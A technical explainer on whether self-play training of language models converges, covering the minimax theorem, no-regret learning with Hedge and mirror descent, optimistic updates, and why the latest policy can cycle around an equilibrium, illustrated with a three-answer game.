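# Convergence guarantees for self-play when one model plays both sides and judges itself

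## What does the minimax theorem promise?

In self-play, a machine learning system improves by playing against itself or recent copies of itself. Programs for backgammon, chess and Go made the method famous, and developers now use it to train large language models. One network may write two answers for a judge to compare, play both attacker and defender, or set problems and solve them. In some cases the same network also decides which side won.

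Game theory provides the mathematical reason to expect self-play training to converge. Minimax theorems establish that certain two-player games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Theorems on learning in games give conditions under which players who keep adjusting to each other approach that equilibrium. Both kinds of theorem assume two separate players and a fixed payoff, so they may not apply to a single model that plays both sides and judges itself.

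For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this distribution is its policy. The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, and training changes the policy only by changing them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a judge scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge can be a person, a second model, or a program that runs tests. An external judge's verdicts don't depend on the weights being trained. A self-judge is the model being trained. It is frozen if an old copy gives the verdicts and live if the current weights do.

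### A game with three answers

In a simple example, one prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c. Two players each submit an answer without knowing the other's choice. A noisy judge picks the winner, preferring a to b 90% of the time, b to c 70% of the time and c to a 60% of the time. The payoff matrix lists the first player's chance of winning for every pair of choices.

| First player's answer | against a | against b | against c |
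|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two players' chances always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting one half from every entry turns it into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This doesn't change either player's incentives, so results about one kind of game carry over to the other.

The preferences run in a circle, so no scoring rule can reproduce them. It would have to score a above b, b above c, and c above a. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such circles are likely when a developer pools many raters, even if each rater is consistent. Any consistent ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the three comparisons above, so pooling consistent raters could give probabilities that sum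 to at most 2. The three probabilities here sum to 2.2, so some of the inconsistency must come from the judge itself.

Suppose the first player has to commit to one answer and the second player finds out which. If the first player commits to *a*, the second player replies with *c* and wins 60% of the time, which leaves the first player a 40% chance of winning. Committing to *c* leaves 30%, and committing to *b* leaves 10%, so 40% is the most that the first player can guarantee. If the second player commits instead, the first player can always find a reply that wins at least 60% of the time, so replying instead of committing raises the first player's guaranteed chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

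Randomising removes that advantage. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a policy is exactly this, since sampling an answer from a model means drawing from its distribution. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, write the expected payoff when the first player uses the mix x and the second uses y as a sum over all pairs of actions:

u(x, y) = Σ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ

The matrix entry is aᵢⱼ, and xᵢyⱼ is the probability that the players choose actions i and j. A best response to y is any x that maximizes u against y. The strategies x and y form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other.

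Finding the equilibrium takes three inequalities. A mix with probabilities pₐ, p_b and p_c is safe if no single answer beats it more than half the time. Working with the zero-sum version of the matrix:

- against a: 0.1p_c − 0.4p_b ≥ 0, so p_c ≥ 4p_b
- against b: 0.4pₐ − 0.2p_c ≥ 0, so 2pₐ ≥ p_c
- against c: 0.2p_b − 0.1pₐ ≥ 0, so 2p_b ≥ pₐ

Together, these inequalities give p_c ≤ 2pₐ ≤ 4p_b ≤ p_c, so all three must be equalities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only safe mix is 2/7 on a, 1/7 on b and 4/7 on c.

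Answer c gets more than half the weight, even though it wins only 47% of the time against an even mix of the three. Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Because a beats b by a wide margin, the mix must include a lot of c, which beats a, to keep a from winning more than half the time against it.

This mix is the best a player can do in the worst case. Every answer wins exactly half the time against it, so a player who uses it gains nothing from an opponent's bad play. An opponent who always plays b still wins 50% of the time, though always playing a would beat that opponent 90% of the time. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, notes that critics have called the solution too defensive for this sort of reason.

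Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that worst-case standard. It is the best possible opponent's payoff minus the value of the game, which is the payoff that each side can guarantee (here 50%). Against the uniform mix, which plays each answer a third of the time, a wins 60% of the time, c 47% and b 43%. The best reply is a, so the mix has an exploitability of 0.10. Always playing a also has an exploitability of 0.10, because c beats it 60% of the time. A low exploitability therefore doesn't mean that a strategy resembles the equilibrium, which plays a only 2/7 of the time.

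The duality gap does the same job for a pair of strategies. Add what the first player could gain by switching to a best response to what the second player could gain by doing so. In a zero-sum game the current payoff cancels out of the sum, leaving

gap(x, y) = (the largest u(x′, y) over all x′) − (the smallest u(x, y′) over all y′)

The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. When both players use the uniform mix, the gap is 0.20. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) states its convergence theorem in terms of this gap.

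### The theorem and its premises

The first general result is due to von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"). As Kjeldsen reconstructs the paper, he began by simplifying what a game is. A strategy, in his sense, is a complete plan that covers every situation the player might meet. With that definition even a long game reduces to one choice per player, and each makes that choice without knowing the other's. He then let the players randomise and proved that, for any finite two-player zero-sum game,

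max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left side has the first player commit to a mix before the second replies, and the right side reverses the order. The left side can never exceed the right, because replying is never worse than committing. By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal when players can use mixed strategies, and their shared value is called the value of the game. In the three-answer game, mixing brings the guarantees of 40% and 60% to 50%. A player can reveal an equilibrium mix in advance without lowering their own guarantee.

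Later versions relax the setting. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) treats strategy sets that are convex and compact, with non-empty interiors, and a continuous payoff that is concave in the first player's strategy and convex in the second's. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, needed less. His premises are these:

- Both strategy sets are convex, meaning that any blend of two available strategies is itself available, and compact, which for sets of probabilities over finitely many answers means that they include their own limit points.
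- For each fixed y, the payoff is quasi-concave in x: the strategies that earn at least c form a convex set, whatever the number c. For each fixed x, it is quasi-convex in y: the strategies that concede at most c form a convex set.
- The payoff is upper semicontinuous in x and lower semicontinuous in y. Roughly, it may jump, but it can't approach a peak or a trough and then fail to reach it.

Under these premises, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. Sion also shows that only one of the two strategy sets needs to be compact if the other premises hold.

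The extra generality is useful for language models because developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and the payoff is then no longer a plain weighted sum of matrix entries. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a game in which each player's payoff is its win probability, minus a penalty for its own drift, plus the same penalty on its opponent's drift. This game is still constant-sum, and each player's payoff is concave in its own policy and convex in its opponent's, so the theorem applies.

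The theorem can fail if any one of its premises is dropped. If the players can't mix strategies, the strategy sets aren't convex and the three-answer game goes back to 40% against 60%. Compactness fails in the game where each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mix one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost always, so neither can guarantee any positive chance of winning. The payoff must also be concave in the first player's choice. Suppose both players pick a point between 0 and 1, and the first player's payoff is the squared distance between them, which is convex in that player's choice. A second player who replies can copy the point and hold the payoff to 0, but one who commits first can guarantee no better than 1/4. For semicontinuity, Sion gives a counterexample on the same interval, a game with a jump at one half in which committing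 first guarantees 0 and replying guarantees 1.

Independent choice doesn't appear in either list of premises because the notation already contains it. The maximum over x covers the first player's whole set for every y, so each player must be able to change strategy while the other's stays fixed. The product xᵢyⱼ in the payoff formula also requires the two players to draw their actions independently. If one random number picked both answers, so that the players always submitted the same one, each would win half the time under every mix and the matrix would have no effect.

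### Why symmetric games come out even

The three-answer game is symmetric because both players choose from the same answers and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. A symmetric zero-sum game has value zero. Karlin and Peres prove this by matching a strategy against itself. If the first player had a mix that guaranteed a payoff V against everything, it would guarantee V against an opponent using the same mix. But the payoff in that match is zero by symmetry, so V can't be above zero. The same argument from the other seat shows that the value can't be below zero. When payoffs are win probabilities, the value is therefore 50%. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, adds that both players in a symmetric game have the same set of optimal strategies, so a single policy can fill both seats at equilibrium.

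This depends on the judge treating the seats alike. If it favours whichever answer it reads first, the matrix loses its symmetry and the 50% is no longer guaranteed. The 50% also doesn't measure quality, because the equilibrium policy is the one that no rival can beat according to this judge, whose preferences may not track quality.

A game in which the players have different roles can favor one of them. In an example from Karlin and Peres, one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps any coins in it. The value of the game is two thirds of a coin to the picker, so the hider loses on average even with perfect play. Similarly, an attacker could usually win at an equilibrium with a defender.

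### Existence without a method

Raghavan gives a short proof of von Neumann's theorem that shows where the premises are used. The proof starts from any pair of mixes and computes, for each action, how much its player would gain by switching to it outright while the opponent's mix stays the same. It then adds only the positive gains to the probabilities of their actions and rescales each mix so that its probabilities sum to 1. This rule is a continuous map from pairs of mixes to pairs of mixes. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

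At the fixed point, no action offers a positive gain. The gains average to zero under the player's current mix, so some action in use has a gain of zero or less. If any other action had a positive gain, the rescaling would shrink the probability of the first one and the point would move. So neither player can improve, and the pair is an equilibrium. The proof uses compactness and convexity to apply Brouwer's theorem, and independence to compute the gains. It uses opposed payoffs only in the last step. Games without them also have equilibria, but opposed payoffs are needed to turn an equilibrium into a single value that each player can secure whatever the other does.

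This argument does not imply that applying the rule repeatedly leads to the fixed point. If two players both use the uniform mix, applying the rule once raises the weight on a from 33% to 39% and lowers the weight on c to 30%, although the equilibrium has 57% on c. A cruder rule, in which a player always switches to the best reply to the last answer, does worse because it cycles endlessly from a to c to b and back to a.

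Raghavan notes that the existence theorem gives no way to compute optimal strategies, and points to linear programming as an efficient method. That method works when the payoff matrix is small enough to write down. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens each. This number is finite, so von Neumann's theorem covers the game over all possible policies and an equilibrium exists. The only practical way to approach it, however, is to play, observe some payoffs and adjust, and determining whether that works requires theorems about learning.

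### Three kinds of self-play training

In preference self-play, two policies answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. *RSPO* (2025) treats this as a game between two language models whose payoff is linear in each policy, which is the case von Neumann's minimax theorem covers. The game is symmetric, so developers usually train one model against its own samples. In Swamy and colleagues' method, the model produces several answers, the judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. The judge may be a model trained on human comparisons or a language model instructed to compare two answers.

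Attacker-defender training pits a policy that writes harmful or misleading prompts against one that has to respond safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of weights for both, with different instructions for each role. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the result. Separate classifiers then check whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins by drawing out a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request, and each role loses what the other gains from these outcomes. The defender sees the attack before it answers, but this doesn't break the rule about independent choices because its policy is a complete plan in von Neumann's sense, with a response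 for every possible attack.

In proposer-solver training, one role invents tasks and the other attempts them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a single model do both for coding problems. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which studies the same system, an environment checks each proposed task and supplies the correct solution, and training then updates the model on both roles together. The proposer is rewarded for tasks that are hard but learnable, so its objective isn't simply the opposite of the solver's. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) includes a version with directly opposed objectives, in which the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver.

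### Five assumptions

Applying these theorems to a trained model relies on five assumptions. The minimax theorem itself assumes convexity, independence, opposed payoffs and a fixed payoff. The fixed payoff hardly looks like an assumption, because the theorem concerns a single matrix. The fifth assumption, accurate feedback, matters only once the players have to learn.

1. Convex strategy sets: if the model can produce two policies, it can also produce every blend of them. This holds for the set of all probability distributions over answers. It may not hold for the distributions that one network can represent.
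2. Independent choices: each player can change its strategy while the other's stays the same, and the two draw their actions separately.
3. Opposed payoffs: whatever one player gains, the other loses, up to an added constant. Side rewards can upset this. Liu and colleagues, for instance, also pay the attacker for keeping the intent of the seed request, and the defender has no matching loss.
4. Fixed payoffs: the same pair of answers earns the same expected payoff in every round, however much the players have changed in between.
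5. Accurate feedback: the scores that drive the updates match the payoffs of the game whose equilibrium is the goal, at least on average.

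## What does mirror descent guarantee when two players learn against each other?

Theorems about learning in games measure a player by its regret. Take what the best single strategy would have earned over all T rounds against the opponent's actual play, and subtract what the player did earn. If xₜ is the player's strategy in round t, and uₜ(i) is what answer i would have earned in that round, then

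Regret(T) = (the largest Σₜ ⟨x, uₜ⟩ over all x) − Σₜ ⟨xₜ, uₜ⟩

Here ⟨x, uₜ⟩ is the expected payoff of x, the sum of each answer's probability times its payoff.

Suppose the opponent in the three-answer game plays b for six rounds and then c for four. A player who sticks to the uniform mix wins 5.53 rounds on average. Always playing a would have won 7.0, more than always playing b or c, so the player's regret is 1.47. Playing a six times and then switching to b would have won 8.2, but regret only compares the player with strategies that never switch. The comparison has to be limited this way because, as Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, no algorithm can keep up with the best reply in every round if an adversary picks the payoffs.

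If regret grows in proportion to T, the player's average regret per round stays constant, and *Lectures on optimization* (2026) calls such bounds trivial. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

### From fictitious play to Hedge

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average play approaches an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

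Fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm, though, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the player's next answer. In the three-answer game, that opponent can keep the player's chance of winning at or below 40% in every round. The value of the game is 50%, so some fixed answer would have won at least half the time against the opponent's average play. The player's regret therefore grows by at least 0.1 per round.

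Mirror descent moves more gradually. Each update solves a small maximisation problem:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximises η⟨x, uₜ⟩ − D(x, xₜ)

The first term is larger for strategies that would have done well in the last round. D measures how far x is from the current strategy, and the step size η sets how much the last round counts relative to that distance. If D is half the squared straight-line distance, the update is gradient ascent followed by a projection back onto the set of probabilities. Relative entropy, D(x, xₜ) = Σᵢ x(i) ln(x(i)/xₜ(i)), is more useful for probabilities. *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* (2024) traces mirror descent to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin.

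With relative entropy, the maximisation has an exact solution. Add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each x(i) to zero:

η uₜ(i) − ln(x(i)/xₜ(i)) − 1 − λ = 0

Solving for x(i) gives xₜ(i) exp(η uₜ(i)) times a constant that is the same for every answer. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) exp(η uₜ(i)) / Σⱼ xₜ(j) exp(η uₜ(j))

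This is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. If both players start from the uniform mix in the three-answer game, one Hedge update with η = 1 moves each to 36.7% on a, 31.1% on b and 32.2% on c. Adding the same amount to every payoff wouldn't change the result, because the extra factor cancels in the division.

If Hedge starts from the uniform mix, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(η × its total payoff so far). Hedge is therefore a softened form of fictitious play. With a very large η, it puts almost all the probability on the best reply to the opponent's past play, and with a small η it spreads the probability out. An opponent can calculate these probabilities, but not which answer the player will draw.

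In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) based an algorithm of this kind on Littlestone and Warmuth's method for combining predictions. They credit Hannan and Blackwell with earlier algorithms that have similar properties, and note that Fudenberg and Levine independently proposed an algorithm equivalent to theirs.

### Why Hedge has low regret

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) has a short proof for losses between 0 and 1, and reversing the signs makes it work for payoffs. Let Uₜ(i) be the total payoff of answer i up to round t. Let Wₜ be the sum of exp(ηUₜ(i)) over all n answers, so W₀ = n. The proof bounds the growth of W from above and below.

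- The final sum is at least as large as its largest term. So ln(W_T/W₀) is at least η times the best answer's total payoff, minus ln n.
- In each round, W grows by the average of exp(ηuₜ(i)) under the player's current mix. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the logarithm of that average to η⟨xₜ, uₜ⟩ + η²/8.

Summing the upper limits over T rounds, comparing them with the lower limit and dividing by η gives

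Regret(T) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large, since the player takes a long time to leave its starting mix. A large η makes the second term large, since the player overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln n / T), which gives

Regret(T) ≤ √((T ln n)/2)

This step size requires knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, a step size that shrinks as √(8 ln n / t) gives a bound slightly more than twice as large.

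The proof works for any payoffs between 0 and 1. The opponent needn't be a learner, the matrix can change every round, and Freund and Schapire even let the opponent see the player's mix before replying. No algorithm can do much better under such broad conditions. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2015), in *Random Walk Perturbations for Online Combinatorial Optimization*, cite a lower bound that matches √((T ln n)/2) when the numbers of rounds and answers are both large.

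### From low regret to an equilibrium

Regret is defined for one player and a list of payoffs, so linking low regret to equilibrium requires a further result. Cai and colleagues credit this classic result to Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Let the first player's payoff be u(x, y) and the second's be 1 − u(x, y). Let R₁ and R₂ be the players' regrets after T rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies over those rounds.

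| Line | Statement | Assumption it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R₁ = maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) | Independent choices: x varies while yₜ stays the same |
| 2 | R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y Σₜ u(xₜ, y) | Independent choices, and opposed payoffs: the second player gains what the first loses |
| 3 | R₁ + R₂ = maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − min_y Σₜ u(xₜ, y) | Opposed payoffs: the payoffs from actual play cancel |
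| 4 | Σₜ u(x, yₜ) = T·u(x, ȳ) and Σₜ u(xₜ, y) = T·u(x̄, y) | Fixed payoffs: the same matrix applies in every round |
| 5 | (R₁ + R₂)/T = gap(x̄, ȳ) | Convex strategy sets: each average is itself a strategy |

The duality gap of the average strategies equals the players' combined regret per round, so it shrinks to zero if both players use no-regret algorithms.

Independent choices matter in lines 1 and 2 because both lines compare actual play with play that didn't happen. The term u(x, yₜ) is what x would have earned in round t only if changing the first player's strategy leaves yₜ unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on whether a different x would have changed the opponent's play in later rounds. The duality gap concerns a single play of the game, in which one player switches strategies and the other doesn't.

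In line 3, the second player's regret has to contain the same sum of actual payoffs as the first player's, with the opposite sign. If the attacker in attacker-defender training also earns a side reward that isn't subtracted from the defender's payoff, the two sums don't fully cancel. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) shows that if both players have low regret in such a game, their play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. But the two players' choices may be correlated, so their average strategies, taken separately, needn't form a Nash equilibrium.

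Line 4 replaces a sum over many opponents with T plays against the average opponent, which works because u is a weighted sum of fixed matrix entries. If the judge's preferences changed from round to round, both players could still have low regret, but there would be no single game for their average strategies to solve. The fifth assumption, accurate feedback, is needed before the table's first line, because Hedge keeps R₁ and R₂ small only if its updates use the real payoffs.

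Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper used a related argument to prove the minimax theorem. In it, a learner plays an opponent who always chooses the best reply, and the learner's average strategy guarantees the value of the game to within its regret per round. Unlike the fixed-point proof, this proof also gives a procedure for finding the equilibrium.

### One learner and its own copy

In a symmetric game, a single learner can fill both seats, which makes yₜ equal to xₜ. A policy beats itself exactly half the time, so the actual payoffs add up to T/2 and line 1 becomes

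R = T·(maxₓ u(x, x̄) − ½)

The expression in brackets is the exploitability of the average policy. It equals R/T, which Hedge's regret bound limits to √(ln n / (2T)). With three answers and 1,000 rounds, the limit is 0.023, so no opponent can beat the average policy more than 52.3% of the time. Freund and Schapire's original constant gives a weaker limit of about 0.048.

The bound depends on the number of answers only through its logarithm, so it looks less hopeless for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and the logarithm of that number is only 1,082. Limiting exploitability to 0.05 then takes about 216,000 updates. Limiting it to 0.01 takes 5.4 million, 25 times as many, because the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of T. Doubling the length of the answers doubles the number of updates.

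These figures assume that training starts from a uniform mix of all token sequences, most of them gibberish. If it starts from a trained model's policy x₀ instead, the same proof works with ln(1/x₀(i)) in place of ln n for each competing answer i. If the starting model gives a good 100-token answer an average probability of one half per token, ln(1/x₀(i)) is 69, compared with 1,082 for ln n. With the step size adjusted, about 14,000 updates are then enough to limit that answer's advantage over the average policy to 0.05. Answers with a lower probability under the starting model need more updates.

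The harder condition is that each update must be exact. Hedge multiplies the probability of every possible answer by the exponential of its true expected payoff against the current policy. No training run can compute all 50,000¹⁰⁰ payoffs for even one update, so the figure of 216,000 exact updates can't be compared directly with the number of gradient steps in a real run.

### Faster rates by predicting the opponent

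Hedge's bound holds even against an adversary who picks the worst possible payoffs, but an opponent who also learns by small steps is much easier to predict. Nemirovski's mirror-prox method exploits this by having both players take a trial step, observe the payoffs there, then return to where they started and take the real step using those payoffs. The error falls in proportion to 1/T rather than 1/√T. *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) derives mirror-prox as a special case of optimistic mirror descent, in which a player updates with a forecast of the next payoffs.

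The simplest forecast is that the next round will look like the last one. In Hedge this means counting the latest payoffs twice:

xₜ₊₁(i) is proportional to exp(η(Uₜ(i) + uₜ(i)))

No trial step is needed, and neither player has to know the matrix or coordinate with the other. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that a player who uses this rule has a regret of at most

(ln n)/η + η Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖² − (1/(4η)) Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

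The first norm is the largest change in any answer's payoff between rounds, and the second is the total change in the player's probabilities. A player's bound therefore rises when its payoffs change quickly and falls when its own strategy changes quickly. With a fixed matrix, the first player's payoffs change only when the second player changes strategy, and by no more than the total change in the second player's probabilities. So if η is at most ½, the positive term in one player's bound is no larger in size than the negative term in the other's, and the two bounds add up to at most the sum of their starting terms. With η = ½, the combined regret is at most 4 ln n however long the game lasts.

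Dividing by T limits the duality gap to 4 ln n / T, and in symmetric self-play the exploitability is half the gap. For three answers and 1,000 rounds, the limit on exploitability drops from 0.023 to 0.0022. For 100-token answers, reaching an exploitability of 0.05 takes about 43,000 exact updates instead of 216,000.

The improvement depends on both players using a rule of this type. Against an arbitrary opponent, the best possible regret is again of order √T. Syrgkanis et al. and Rakhlin and Sridharan both give versions whose regret rises to roughly that order when the opponent doesn't use such a rule. A judge whose verdicts change between rounds would also change the payoffs in ways that neither player's negative term cancels.

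### What noisy payoffs cost

During training, a developer sees a sample of answers and the judge's verdicts on them. Each verdict is a win or a loss, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so estimating one answer's chance of winning with a standard error of 0.01 can take 2,500 comparisons. The developer has no measurements for answers the model doesn't sample.

Rakhlin and Sridharan found that the 1/T rate still holds, up to logarithmic factors, when players observe only the exact expected payoffs of four nearby mixed strategies per round. The bound then grows with the number of actions instead of its logarithm. They conjecture that players who see only the payoff of a sampled pair of answers cannot do better than a 1/√T rate, which would remove the benefit of optimism.

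Cai and colleagues give an algorithm for this last setting that holds both policies fixed during step t while it collects d·ln(1/δ)·t⁴ samples, where d is the number of actions and δ sets the risk of failure. The theorem treats every answer as a separate action, so a result for one answer gives no information about another, however similar they are. With three answers and δ = 0.01, the tenth step takes about 138,000 samples. With 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers, even the first step requires an impossible number of samples.

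Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel as samples accumulate, consistent errors persist. If every payoff in the updates is off by up to ε, the true regret can exceed the measured regret by up to 2ε per round. A judge whose win probabilities are off by 0.02 can therefore add 0.04 to the exploitability of the average policy, and more training won't remove it.

### Why averaging policies is awkward for a language model

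The guarantee applies to x̄, the average of every policy used during training. With three possible answers, this average is a list of three numbers, which the player can update during training. A language model's policy exists only as a set of weights, so to sample from the average, a developer would have to keep every past copy, pick one at random for each prompt and let it write the whole answer. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies take up 14 terabytes and 216,000 copies about 3 petabytes.

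Picking a copy at random for each token doesn't reproduce the average policy. Suppose one copy always answers "left left" and another always answers "right right". The average policy gives each of those answers half the time. Switching copies at random between tokens gives "left right" or "right left" half the time, although neither copy ever would. Getting the right probabilities token by token requires running every copy and weighting each one according to how likely it was to write the tokens so far.

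Averaging the weights gives yet another policy. Suppose a model has one weight *w* and chooses *a* over *b* with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Copies with *w* = 0 and *w* = 4 choose *a* 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%, but a model with the averaged weight, *w* = 2, chooses it 88% of the time. The gap can be much larger in a network with several layers. If *w* is the product of two weights, copies with weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both choose *a* 98% of the time, but a model with their averaged weights, (0, 0), chooses it only half the time.

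A developer could train a new model to imitate samples from all the old copies. If the imitation's probability for any set of answers differs from the average policy's by at most ε, its exploitability is at most ε higher. But this adds a second training run, and the developer has to keep the old copies until they have produced the samples. Developers usually deploy the latest copy instead, which the regret proof doesn't cover. Cai and colleagues note that under mirror descent the latest strategies can cycle even while their average converges.

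## Does the latest strategy converge, or only the average?

If a policy circles the equilibrium during training, its average over the run can be almost unexploitable, but the copy the developer deploys depends on when the run stopped. Plain Hedge circles in many games. Several modified updates make the latest strategy converge, but their guarantees give slower rates or need stronger conditions than the guarantee for the average.

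### The replicator equation

The circling is easiest to see when the steps are very small. Take logarithms of the Hedge update, divide by η and let η shrink to zero. The result is the replicator equation, which biologists use as a model of natural selection:

(dx(i)/dt) / x(i) = u(i) − ⟨x, u⟩

Each answer's probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. From here on, a payoff is a win probability minus one half. A policy beats itself half the time, so the average payoff in self-play is zero.

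Relative entropy measures how far the current strategy x is from the equilibrium x*. Its rate of change is

dD(x*, x)/dt = −Σᵢ x*(i) (dx(i)/dt) / x(i) = −⟨x*, u⟩ = 0

The last step holds because the equilibrium of the three-answer game wins exactly half the time against every answer, and so against any mix of them. The strategy therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium or further from it.

In this game, constant relative entropy means that pₐ² p_b p_c⁴ stays constant. Starting from the uniform mix, the strategy follows a closed loop on which the probability of a ranges from 10% to 55%, b from 2% to 39% and c from 31% to 81%. Exploitability stays at or above 0.02 and rises above 0.11 each time around the loop.

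The average strategy over a full lap is still exactly the equilibrium. Each ln x(i) returns to its starting value after the lap, so each answer's payoff must have averaged zero, and only the equilibrium gives every answer a payoff of zero.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that strategies cycle in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every answer positive probability. From almost every starting pair, the strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds for a family of regularised learning rules in continuous time, so replacing relative entropy with another distance doesn't stop the cycling.

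A result for "almost every" pair of strategies (x, y) may not cover self-play, where x always equals y, because such pairs have measure zero. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) prove recurrence for a single strategy that plays itself. With three answers, they show that every orbit is a closed loop.

Most of the answers a language model could give are gibberish, which no equilibrium would use. In a game with such useless answers, their probabilities fall toward zero, but the probabilities of the other answers can keep cycling. For example, Boone and Piliouras add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that loses heavily to the other three. Play converges to the equilibrium if all four moves start with equal probability, but from a slightly different start, the fourth move disappears and the probabilities of the other three cycle forever. Mertikopoulos and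 colleagues find that convergence is guaranteed only when the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, as when one answer beats every other.

### Why Hedge drifts outward

Actual training takes steps of finite size, and these make matters worse. For Hedge, the calculation above becomes

D(x*, xₜ₊₁) − D(x*, xₜ) = ln Σⱼ xₜ(j) exp(η uₜ(j))

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and here the average of the logarithms is η⟨xₜ, uₜ⟩ = 0. So the relative entropy rises in every round unless all the payoffs are equal, which happens only at the equilibrium. The rise is about η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs under the current mix.

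With η = 1, the first step from the uniform mix raises the relative entropy from 0.143 to 0.146. Close to the equilibrium, the relative entropy grows by 1.1% per round and doubles in about 61 rounds, or roughly one lap. With η = 0.1, doubling takes about 6,100 rounds, or ten laps. Smaller steps slow the drift, but no step size reverses it. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that Hedge with a constant step diverges to the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero.

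### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Hedge drifts because it uses the payoffs at the old strategy for the whole step, although the opponent is moving too. Suppose it could use the payoffs at the next strategy instead:

xₜ₊₁(i) is proportional to xₜ(i) exp(η uₜ₊₁(i))

The same algebra then shows that the relative entropy to the equilibrium falls by at least D(xₜ₊₁, xₜ) in each round. But in self-play uₜ₊₁ depends on xₜ₊₁, so a learner can't compute the update directly and has to approximate it.

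The optimistic rule from the previous section, which counts the latest payoffs twice, assumes that the payoffs will change as much as they did last time:

xₜ₊₁(i) is proportional to xₜ(i) exp(η(2uₜ(i) − uₜ₋₁(i)))

The extragradient update takes a trial step instead of using a forecast, as in mirror-prox, so it needs two sets of payoffs per round. Korpelevich introduced the gradient version in 1976.

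In the three-answer game with η = 1, either update shrinks the relative entropy by about 1.1% per round near the equilibrium, the same rate at which Hedge increases it. Exploitability then takes about 400 rounds to fall to a tenth of its value.

Popov proved in 1980 that the last iterate of the optimistic gradient method converges. Orabona (2026) sets out the proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. It uses the same assumptions as the regret argument, but at different steps. Below, z is the pair (x, y), z* is an equilibrium pair, and g(z) lists the payoffs of every answer for both players.

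| Line | Statement | Assumption it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨g(z), z* − z⟩ = u(x*, y) − u(x, y*) ≥ 0 | Independent choices: each player's payoffs hold the opponent still. Opposed payoffs: the payoff from actual play cancels |
| 2 | ‖g(z) − g(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖ | Fixed payoffs: g changes only when the players move |
| 3 | If η < 1/(3L), the squared distance to z*, plus a small correction, falls by at least a fixed multiple of the squared step lengths | Accurate feedback: the steps follow the real g |
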